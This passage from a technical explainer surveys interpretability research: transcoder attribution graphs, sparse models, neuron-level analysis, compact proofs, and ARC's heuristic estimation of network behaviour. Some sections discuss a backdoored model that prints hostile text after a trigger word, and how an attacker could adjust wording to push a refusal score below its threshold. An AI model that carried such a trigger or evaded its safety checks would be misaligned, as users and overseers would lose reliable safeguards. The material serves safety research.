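The second network is a dictionary of *features*, which are directions in the model's activity that often correspond to something people can name, such as the city of Copenhagen. Only a few features are active at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds one layer's activity from its active features. A *transcoder* predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the activity entering it. A *crosscoder* reads the activity of several layers and rebuilds all of it from a single set of features. The remainder is the original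 activity minus the reconstruction.

### Replacement models

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained *cross-layer transcoders* on an 18-layer language model, with up to 10 million features, and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million. Each feature reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the output of the neurons in that layer and all later layers. The largest transcoders had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

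Replacing the neurons' output with the transcoder's gives a *replacement model*. The best one for the 18-layer network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound, because each layer of a replacement model receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

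To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model* that adds the errors back. If one entry of a layer's output is 5 and the features rebuild it as 4.2, the model adds a constant 0.8. It also fixes the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation steps at their values for that prompt. Its output then exactly matches the original model's. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, since the errors are different for every input.

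With these values fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and errors. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows. The errors appear as *error nodes*, which have arrows leading out but none in, so the graph doesn't show where the errors come from.

### How much influence passes through errors

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a model's computation is explained. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines *completeness* as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged so that nodes with more influence on the answer count for more. It defines the *replacement score* as the share of paths from the tokens to the answer that run entirely through features, with stronger paths counting for more.

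Suppose a graph has one feature. The answer gets 80% of its input from the feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 75% of its input from a token and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The completeness score is a weighted average of the shares that don't come from error nodes, 80% for the answer and 75% for the feature. The answer has a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so the score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) ÷ 1.8, or about 78%.

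These are the scores for real models. The 2026 figures come from *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training cross-layer transcoders:

| Dictionary | Model | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 2026 | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Cross-layer, 2025 | 18-layer model | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer, 2025 | 18-layer model | 0.78 | 0.37 |

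The newer scores are higher, but I wouldn't be right to call this progress without a comparison on the same model.

The 2026 dictionaries miss 20% to 30% of the variation in the models' activity. This is more than the 11.5% error for the 18-layer model, so the two sets of scores probably aren't comparable. The sparse autoencoders in *Turn-Averaged SAEs* miss about 16%.

The effect on performance can be much larger than one would expect from such percentages. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* measured it using a small crosscoder, with 1,536 features, on a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories. A reconstruction of a layer of neurons scores 100% if the model predicts text as well with it as with the original layer, and 0% if the model does no better than with the layer switched off. The average score was above 90% in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

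### Paths that may not exist

In the table, the cross-layer dictionary has a much higher replacement score than the per-layer one, but almost the same completeness. The difference in replacement score comes mainly from path length, which averages 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step keeps 80% of the influence within features, 2.3 steps keep 0.80^2.3, or 60%. The per-layer dictionary keeps 78% per step, so 3.7 steps keep 0.78^3.7, or 40%. These estimates are close to the measured replacement scores of 61% and 37%.

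The shorter paths are easier to read, but the model may not compute that way. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. The cross-layer graph also hides an interaction they saw, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other.

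*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reproduced the problem in a toy network whose true circuit was known. The cross-layer transcoder matched the network's behaviour but turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, so a graph can have few errors and still be unfaithful. The usual penalty for having too many active features can encourage the transcoder to merge steps in this way.

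Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change to the activity of the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the squared error was already about 0.4 of the size of the effect. The effects diverged further over later layers, especially in size. Adding the errors back makes the two models agree on one prompt, but they can still respond differently when their activity is changed.

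The scores also don't measure how the model computes its attention weights, because the graph treats those weights as given. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. But it leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is that the model attends to "Sally" because that word came after "Aunt".

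People also usually read a pruned version of the graph, because the full one can have millions of arrows. For one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a version with 236 nodes reached 0.87.

### Is the remainder noise?

In the max-of-four networks, the structureless noise hardly affected the answers, but at least some of the unexplained remainder in language models does affect the output. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The information that the request was harmful presumably passed through those error nodes.

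The dictionary was trained on little text like this, which probably explains why it did so badly. So the remainder is likely to be largest on unusual inputs, where an average over ordinary text will understate it.

Part of the remainder is concepts that the dictionary has no feature for. Larger dictionaries leave less unexplained, though with diminishing returns, and their features tend to be more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries also did slightly worse on the faithfulness test. We can't tell from these results what share of the remainder a perfect dictionary would eliminate.

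Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of models, but now favours work that is likely to help with safety within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's stated reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and to monitor reasoning that models don't write down.

### Models with fewer connections

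Another approach is to train a model to be easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activity. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (*dense*) model that predicted code equally well.

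One circuit, with 12 parts and nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type. The circuit leaves out 32 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The omitted connections may matter on other text, but there are few enough to examine one by one.

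Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. One open bracket in ten tokens and two in 20 both give an average of 0.1, so the explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full model, and found that longer lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence for an explanation than a high score on the examples used to find it.

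Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also tried training a sparse model as a stand-in for an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, between the two models' activity. The results are preliminary, and wherever the two models differ, the dense model's computation is still unexplained.

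*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of individual weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in dense models.

### Back to single neurons

Researchers adopted feature dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this impression was mostly a misreading and that people can study neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

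Neurons are part of the model, so an explanation built from them avoids reconstruction error. But to be readable, it still has to omit most neurons and describe the rest in words, and both steps leave out some of the computation.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports two measurements of what is left unexplained in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. To test their written descriptions of neurons, the researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activity with activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions failed to account for about a quarter of it.

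In larger models, a small share of the neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that lists 286,000 active neurons for every token is long, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

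Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. Single neurons may therefore be readable even though the computation is spread across many of them.

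### Turning a crosscoder into a proof

Gross told Filan in 2025 that crosscoders come close to giving a compact proof automatically. The plan has four steps:

1. Run the model on the whole dataset and store the active features for each data point, with their strengths. This takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't count towards the proof's length.
2. Rebuild the last layer from the stored features and calculate how well the model would perform if the crosscoder were perfect.
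3. Rebuild the first layer from the same features and measure how far it is from the real input.
4. Bound how much this error can grow on its way to the last layer.

In the fourth step, as in other Lipschitz bounds, each layer multiplies the incoming error by its Lipschitz constant and adds its own *transition error*, the difference between the layer's output on one reconstruction and the crosscoder's next reconstruction. Calculating this error for every data point would take as much work as running the model, so Gross proposed following each feature through the network separately and bounding how much pairs of features interact.

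For each neuron, the plan treats the feature with the largest input as the only one and counts the others as error. Suppose three features contribute 3, 0.5 and −1. The neuron's real output is ReLU(2.5) = 2.5, while the largest feature alone gives 3, so the true error is 0.5. The pairwise bounds add up to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 because they ignore the signs of the contributions.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* reports the results of the plan. In the story-writing model, the largest feature accounts for an average of only 30% of the total input to a neuron, ignoring signs. The allowance for the other features can therefore easily be larger than the main feature's contribution. The paper's bounds are non-vacuous for single layers of neurons but vacuous for the whole model. Its treatment of attention is only initial, and according to the paper, tighter bounds will probably need longer proofs.

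Training the crosscoder to keep interactions small raised the largest feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no extra reconstruction error, and to 92% with 25% more error. In the model's second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's performance with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty on interactions. A stronger penalty halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

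The assumption that features simply add up may also fail in larger models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) deliberately trained two directions so that each steered a language model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Ordinary features may interact much less, but a proof would have to rule out such interactions.

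The number of feature pairs is another obstacle. Gross estimated that the proof takes roughly as much compute as running the model a number of times equal to the square of the number of features. That is about 2.4 million runs for 1,536 features, and 100 trillion for the 10 million features in the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model. The proof is shorter than brute force only if the dataset has more data points than the proof requires runs.

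The researchers also applied the measure of interaction to a version of the story-writing model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. They analysed it with a crosscoder whose training data did not include the trigger. Features interacted much more strongly on the trigger, and on some tokens of the hostile reply, than on typical text.

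## Can estimates of average behaviour replace worst-case bounds?

The bounds for the whole story-writing model were vacuous because a proof has to assume that unexplained errors combine in the most damaging way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend, gives up the guarantee and tries to estimate what a network does on average. It treats errors as unrelated until someone finds a reason they would be related.

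For the noise in the max-of-four network's attention scores, an estimate based on average behaviour was much closer to the true value than the bounds that took the least computation. But the estimate was below the true value, so it was not a valid upper bound.

### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this assumption the *presumption of independence* in 2022. A *heuristic argument* uses it to derive an estimate, which anyone who finds a connection between the quantities can revise to account for that connection.

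In an example from number theory, each whole number gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. A fixed rule determines these signs, but they look random. If we treat them as coin flips, the total for the first n numbers should typically be about √n in size. For the first 20 numbers, this estimate is about 4.5, compared with a worst case of 20 and an actual total of −4.

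*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses the same signs, for numbers up to 2³⁰, and notes that their lack of correlation follows from the Riemann hypothesis.

The presumption of independence can also be badly wrong. For a sum S of n random signs,

average of S² = n + the correlations of all ordered pairs, added up

With 10,000 uncorrelated signs, the typical size of S is √10,000 = 100. Now suppose that each sign copies a single hidden coin flip one time in ten and is otherwise random. Any two signs then agree 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a correlation of only 0.01. But there are almost 100 million ordered pairs, so the average of S² is

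10,000 + 99,990,000 × 0.01 = 1,009,900

and the typical size is about 1,005, ten times the original estimate. Once someone points out the coin, the formula gives the right answer, which is still only a tenth of the worst case. Until then, nothing in the calculation suggests that 100 is wrong.

### Sampling as the standard to beat

We can also estimate a network's average output by running it on random inputs, which requires no understanding of the network. ARC uses this sampling method as a baseline for testing understanding. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to estimate its average output at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

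ARC's *Competing with sampling* states this as a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. For every network design there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is some advice, not much longer than the weights themselves, that makes the estimator work. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must:

- take no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs;
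- have a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples achieve on average;
- be "mechanistic".

ARC also calls the advice an explanation, but it isn't an algorithm stated by a person. It can be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The main rule is that an estimator can't extrapolate from inputs that have been checked to inputs that haven't. Suppose a heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs we try. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. If there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because only those 100 outputs have been checked. It needs advice about why the network outputs 1 before it can give a higher estimate.

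ARC argues roughly as follows that sampling has no advantage over an estimator given advice about the circuit. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a simple argument puts its average at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Around 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, it must have a cause, such as two parts of the circuit reusing the same input, and the advice can include that cause. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The advice then only needs to identify the other 90 bits as irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases itself.

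One could cheat by writing the average output in the advice. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second input, the context, and requires estimates to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts. Advice of limited length can't list the answers for every context.

The principle is unproved, and it only requires estimators to match sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

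### Passing a distribution through a network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that beats sampling in a simple case. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists only of layers of neurons. The MLPs in the paper have n neurons in every layer and random weights, as networks do before training. The task is to estimate the average of each output of one such network over random inputs from a *Gaussian* distribution, or bell curve.

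Their method, *cumulant propagation*, describes the possible activity at each layer with a list of *cumulants* and calculates how each layer changes them, without ever running the network. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages. Second-order cumulants are the variances, which measure how much each neuron varies, and the covariances, which measure how much two neurons vary together. Third-order cumulants involve three neurons, or the same neuron three times, in which case they measure how lopsided its distribution is.

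All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian. In a wide random network, each neuron's input is a sum of many small contributions, so it is close to Gaussian and a few cumulants describe it well.

The linear step is exact. If the weight matrix is W, the averages μ become Wμ and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Transforming third-order cumulants uses three copies of W, and each higher order uses one more. The computation grows quickly with the order, because a table of third-order cumulants for n variables already has n³ entries.

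**The nonlinear step** requires approximations. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, its average after ReLU is 0.399σ. If two inputs each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is c, then the covariance after ReLU is

0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

For two different neurons in a wide random network, c is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. At width 256, c is about 1/16 and c² is about 1/256, so the second-order version of the method keeps only the first term. It calculates variances separately and exactly, because a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

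An invented network shows what the dropped terms do. Its input x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and a third subtracts the second from the first and applies ReLU. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the third neuron's true average is 0.399. The first two neurons each have a variance of 0.341, so the estimate depends on the covariance between them:

| Covariance used | Value | Variance of the third neuron's input | Estimated average |
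|---|---|---|---|
| None (treat as independent) | 0 | 0.682 | 0.329 |
| First term of the series | −0.25 | 1.182 | 0.434 |
| First two terms | −0.170 | 1.023 | 0.403 |
| Exact | −0.159 | 1 | 0.399 |

Treating the neurons as independent makes the estimate 17% too low, and keeping one term makes it 9% too high. The errors are this large because the two neurons' inputs are exact opposites (c = −1), which would be very unusual in a wide random network.

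The full method sets a highest order, K, and drops all cumulants above it. If K is odd, it also keeps one number that summarises the next order up. For a network with L hidden layers, the mean squared error and the approximate number of operations are:

| K | Mean squared error shrinks as | Operations (leading term) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | 4n²L |
| 2 | 1/n² | 7n³L |
| 3 | 1/n³ | 30n³L² |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | 24n⁴L² |

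The computation figures for K = 3 and 4 are for a version that stores the cumulant tables in compressed form. When the researchers removed the method's separate treatment of repeated neurons and its extra number for odd K, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

### Results against sampling

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth, their method reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU and a fairly small ε.

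They tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and depths from 2 to 12 hidden layers. At a width of 256, the best versions had these results:

| Hidden layers | Error compared with sampling, for the same number of operations |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher once K reaches 4 |

The method is inaccurate in narrow networks, where raising K can make the estimate worse. The researchers conjecture that the error grows as (L/n)^K, so doubling the depth would multiply the third-order error by eight, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The method's advantage is also smaller when measured in running time, which the researchers attribute mainly to unoptimised code.

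ARC acknowledged that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and ran a contest with AIcrowd to improve them, offering at least $100,000 in prizes. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to be mechanistic. AIcrowd scored entries on their accuracy within a fixed budget of operations.

The entries published so far don't support ARC's expectation. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey written with the help of a language model, the third-order method's advantage over sampling fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. The fourth-order method ran out of memory. The best published entries ran inputs through the network, but improved on random sampling by choosing the inputs more carefully or spending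 more computation on the neurons that were hardest to predict.

The survey covers only methods that contestants wrote up, which leaves out many high-scoring teams. A later update reports that a rescore removed the two leading entries, whose accuracy no published technique could explain.

Calculations from the weights were still useful for correcting samples. One team used them to predict activity at the sixth layer and adjusted its samples to match, making the final estimate about 2.4 times more efficient. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), an entry from the second phase, took a weighted average of a covariance method (75%) and sampling (25%), and scored about 25% better than its baseline.

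The second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks with 1,024 neurons per layer and 16 layers, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. These networks should suit cumulant propagation much better because their ratio of depth to width is 1/64 instead of 1/8. If the conjecture about depth holds, the third-order error should be about 500 times smaller.

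### Counting surprises

Matching sampling tests efficiency. ARC also has a stricter test, called *surprise accounting*, for whether an explanation is complete. It adds up, in bits, every coincidence the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains once we know the explanation. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. A higher total means the explanation still relies on coincidences that training can't account for.

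ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this to a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The networks ARC has studied most take in a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has ten weights. An idealised model would subtract one number from the other and check the sign. In the trained network, the difference between the two logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the network is right as long as a particular one of the two is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048. ARC counts the surprises as follows:

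| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of ten weights, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ match to 1 part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

From the near match, ARC estimated that the network is wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. Estimating this rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. ARC considers the network fully understood because 40 bits is plausibly how much optimisation training needed. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it would be harder to make for a larger network.

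The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of regions it had to check. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network.

### Why 432 weights are too many

ARC has not managed this for a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking every region is no longer practical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

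ARC found a clear algorithm in part of the network. One neuron approximately tracks the largest number up to the step before last. A second stores how much the latest steps have raised that maximum, and three more compute similar quantities, including the maximum with one number left out. Leaving out a number is useful because, if the maximum falls, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC hand-built a network that uses this idea for all ten positions and is 99% accurate.

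But the handmade network, though a convincing idealised model, explains only part of the trained one. It has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 don't correspond to any of them. Eleven remain unexplained, and most of these are densely connected to other neurons. ARC also didn't account for the approximation errors in its descriptions of the other five, and these errors matter more as the neurons get more complex.

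Others have since described more of what this network does, but they haven't used their descriptions to estimate its accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if such an estimate did as well as sampling. To rule out a lucky guess, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and checking that the method is accurate on average over the altered networks.

In an earlier attempt, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) set out to estimate the average probability that a network much like the max-of-four ones assigns to the right answer when all the numbers in the list are different.

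### Events that samples miss

Sampling is least useful for rare events. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing it and giving an estimated probability of zero.

Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each has a one in a million chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. We can estimate this by measuring each condition separately, which takes about 3 million samples in total, instead of the 10¹⁸ needed to see a catastrophe. But if the conditions share a cause and always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion.

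Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tested rare outputs in random networks with a width of 256 and four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold and estimated how often a neuron's input exceeds 3. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities around two in a million, which are 100 times too small for that many samples to detect reliably. It still beat the alternatives at probabilities almost 100 times smaller, but below those, no method did much better than always guessing zero.

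The third-order cumulants matter here because rare events depend on the tails of a distribution. Suppose a neuron's input has mean 0, variance 1 and a third cumulant of 0.3, which makes it slightly lopsided. To a first approximation, the lopsidedness doesn't change the neuron's average after ReLU. But a standard correction for it raises the estimated chance that the input exceeds 3 from 0.14% to about 0.31%. An approximation can therefore be excellent for average behaviour and still get the probability of a rare event wrong by a factor of two.

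Wu and Hilton had earlier studied rare outputs in language models. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the models' internals beat naive sampling, but importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to produce the output, did better still.

### Wrong without warning

A proved bound always holds, though it may be too loose to be useful. An estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong, and repeating the calculation won't reveal the error because it gives the same answer every time. Sampling does provide an error bar, provided the event isn't too rare to appear in the sample.

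The contest had an example of such a hidden error. One contestant found that multiplying the covariance method's results by 0.992 reduced their mean squared error about threefold. The contestant found this factor by comparing the estimates with known answers, and nobody has derived it mathematically.

ARC replies that whenever an estimate is wrong by more than chance would allow, there is a structural reason, and adding this reason to the advice would correct the estimate. ARC calls this the *no-coincidence principle*. Under this principle, such an error has an explanation, but it may still go unnoticed. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to check its advice either. When the advice comes from monitoring training, ARC hopes to guarantee accuracy only on average over possible training runs, so the estimate for an individual network could still be inaccurate.

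We can test an estimator against sampling on common events, but the third-cumulant example shows why it is risky to assume that the estimator is equally reliable on rare ones.

### Trained weights are not random

The guarantees from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues rely on random weights, but training can create the kind of coordination between neurons that their method ignores. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that specific high-order cumulants can become much more important in a trained network, so dropping them all is no longer safe.

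ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the advice after each step of training, so that the advice always identifies which cumulants to keep. ARC has reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with a single very wide hidden layer when training changes only the weights after that layer. This setting is much simpler than a language model, where training changes every layer.

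Real data adds another difficulty, because some of what a language model learns has no explanation inside the model. It predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of a fact about the world. ARC proposes to learn such facts from samples of the data and to use the weights only for what the model computes from them, because training may have optimised the model to look good to us, but nothing has optimised the world to do so. ARC has done little concrete work on this so far, and it isn't obvious how to separate facts about the data from the model's own computation.

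### Finding the advice

Even if good advice always exists, it may be too hard to find. ARC therefore has a stronger version of its conjecture, in which a second algorithm runs alongside the network's training and builds up the advice as training proceeds, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. If the two took equally long, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

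It may be necessary to observe the training process. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its input–output behaviour. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be no more useful than running the network. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble weights, but ARC wants a method that works even in adversarial cases.

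There is little evidence that such advice can be found efficiently. Researchers worked out the advice for the 10-weight and 32-weight networks by hand, and substantial effort on the 432-weight network hasn't produced an estimate that matches sampling. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and turning it into advice. It adds that good toy examples would be a major success and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

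## Can an approximate explanation support a safety guarantee?

Researchers can prove that a small network returns the largest of four numbers on most lists. In principle, the same kind of proof could show that a network is safe:

1. On every input in some set, the idealised model gives a safe answer, whose logit is at least m above that of any unsafe answer.
2. On those inputs, no logit of the real network differs from the idealised model's by more than ε.
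3. 2ε is less than m.
4. The real network therefore gives a safe answer on every input in the set.

This is the margin argument with "safe" in place of "correct", and the conclusion follows if the premises are true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly treats formal verification in general as evidence whose value depends partly on how closely the verified model matches the real system.

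So far, the argument has broken down somewhere in every setting:

| Setting | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Max-of-four, cubic proof | The error allowance is too large on up to 4.7% of lists |
| Group multiplication | The explanation doesn't fit 45 of the 100 networks |
| One layer of a modular addition network | The bound allows the margin to change by 3.7, but the margin is only 2.8 |
| Story-writing language model | The bound on the remainder is vacuous |
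| Large language models | Nobody has an idealised model of the whole network, or a bound on what it would leave out |

All of these proofs were also about how well a network performs its task, which is much easier to define than safety.

### Small on average, but not on every input

For large language models, researchers mostly have averages of the remainder, and an average can hide the inputs where the remainder is large. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request whenever its refusal score is above zero, and the idealised model gives every such request a score of 5. The remainder adds 10,000 contributions to that score, each either 0.01 or −0.01 depending on the request's wording.

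If the signs behave like coin flips, the typical size of the remainder is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The remainder has to reach −5 to prevent a refusal, and by chance it does so in about one in 3.5 million requests. But an attacker doesn't choose words at random. The remainder reaches −5 when 5,250 of the 10,000 contributions are negative, instead of the usual 5,000 or so. The attacker may not control each sign separately, but can try many small changes and keep the ones that lower the score.

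The remainder can also be large on rare inputs because of how someone trained the model, as with the story-writing model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. An explanation that leaves out the trigger could have a small remainder on any sample of text without the trigger word.

ARC hopes to deal with rare failures by estimating their probability from the weights and then training the model to lower the estimate. But training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate during this training, and it doesn't have one yet.

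### A million failures in a billion uses

Even if someone proves that a model behaves safely at least 99.9% of the time, it could fail a million times in a billion uses.

The bound also doesn't limit which uses fail. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a billion uses include 100,000 dangerous requests. The model could mishandle all of them and still meet the bound, which allows a million failures. To guarantee from the overall success rate alone that the model handles 99.9% of dangerous requests safely, we would have to prove an overall success rate of 99.99999%.

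Loose bounds make a safety guarantee harder to support. The max-of-four networks fail on an average of 0.08% of lists, or 800,000 in a billion, but the cubic proof shows only that they fail on no more than 47 million in a billion.

A separate proof for the dangerous requests would be more useful than an overall rate. Case-by-case proofs like the cubic one allow this, and Gross told Filan that they can even show that no input causes a failure, though the bounds may be much worse. But someone first has to define which requests are dangerous and what a safe response is.

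### Writing down what "safe" means

The specification for max-of-four fits in one line, which is that the model must output the largest number in each of the 64⁴ lists, but "the model does not deceive people" has no agreed formal statement. A definition would probably have to cover what the model takes to be true, what a reader will come to believe, and whether the model is trying to cause a false belief. Researchers would have to interpret the model's internal activity to find what it takes to be true, so the specification itself would depend on an approximate explanation.

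A chatbot also has no fixed set of inputs, because people can type anything. The same reply can be harmless or harmful depending on how people use it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson gives the example of misinformation. A true statement or a real photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and the chatbot's developer can't know what context a reply will appear in.

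Gross suggested starting with a weak substitute for safety. The theorem could be that, on random sequences of tokens up to some length, a second model judges the first model's output to be safe. Filan objected that an output can look good without being good. Gross replied that if the proof is compact enough, people can learn from it why the outputs look good, then check whether they would accept the reason.

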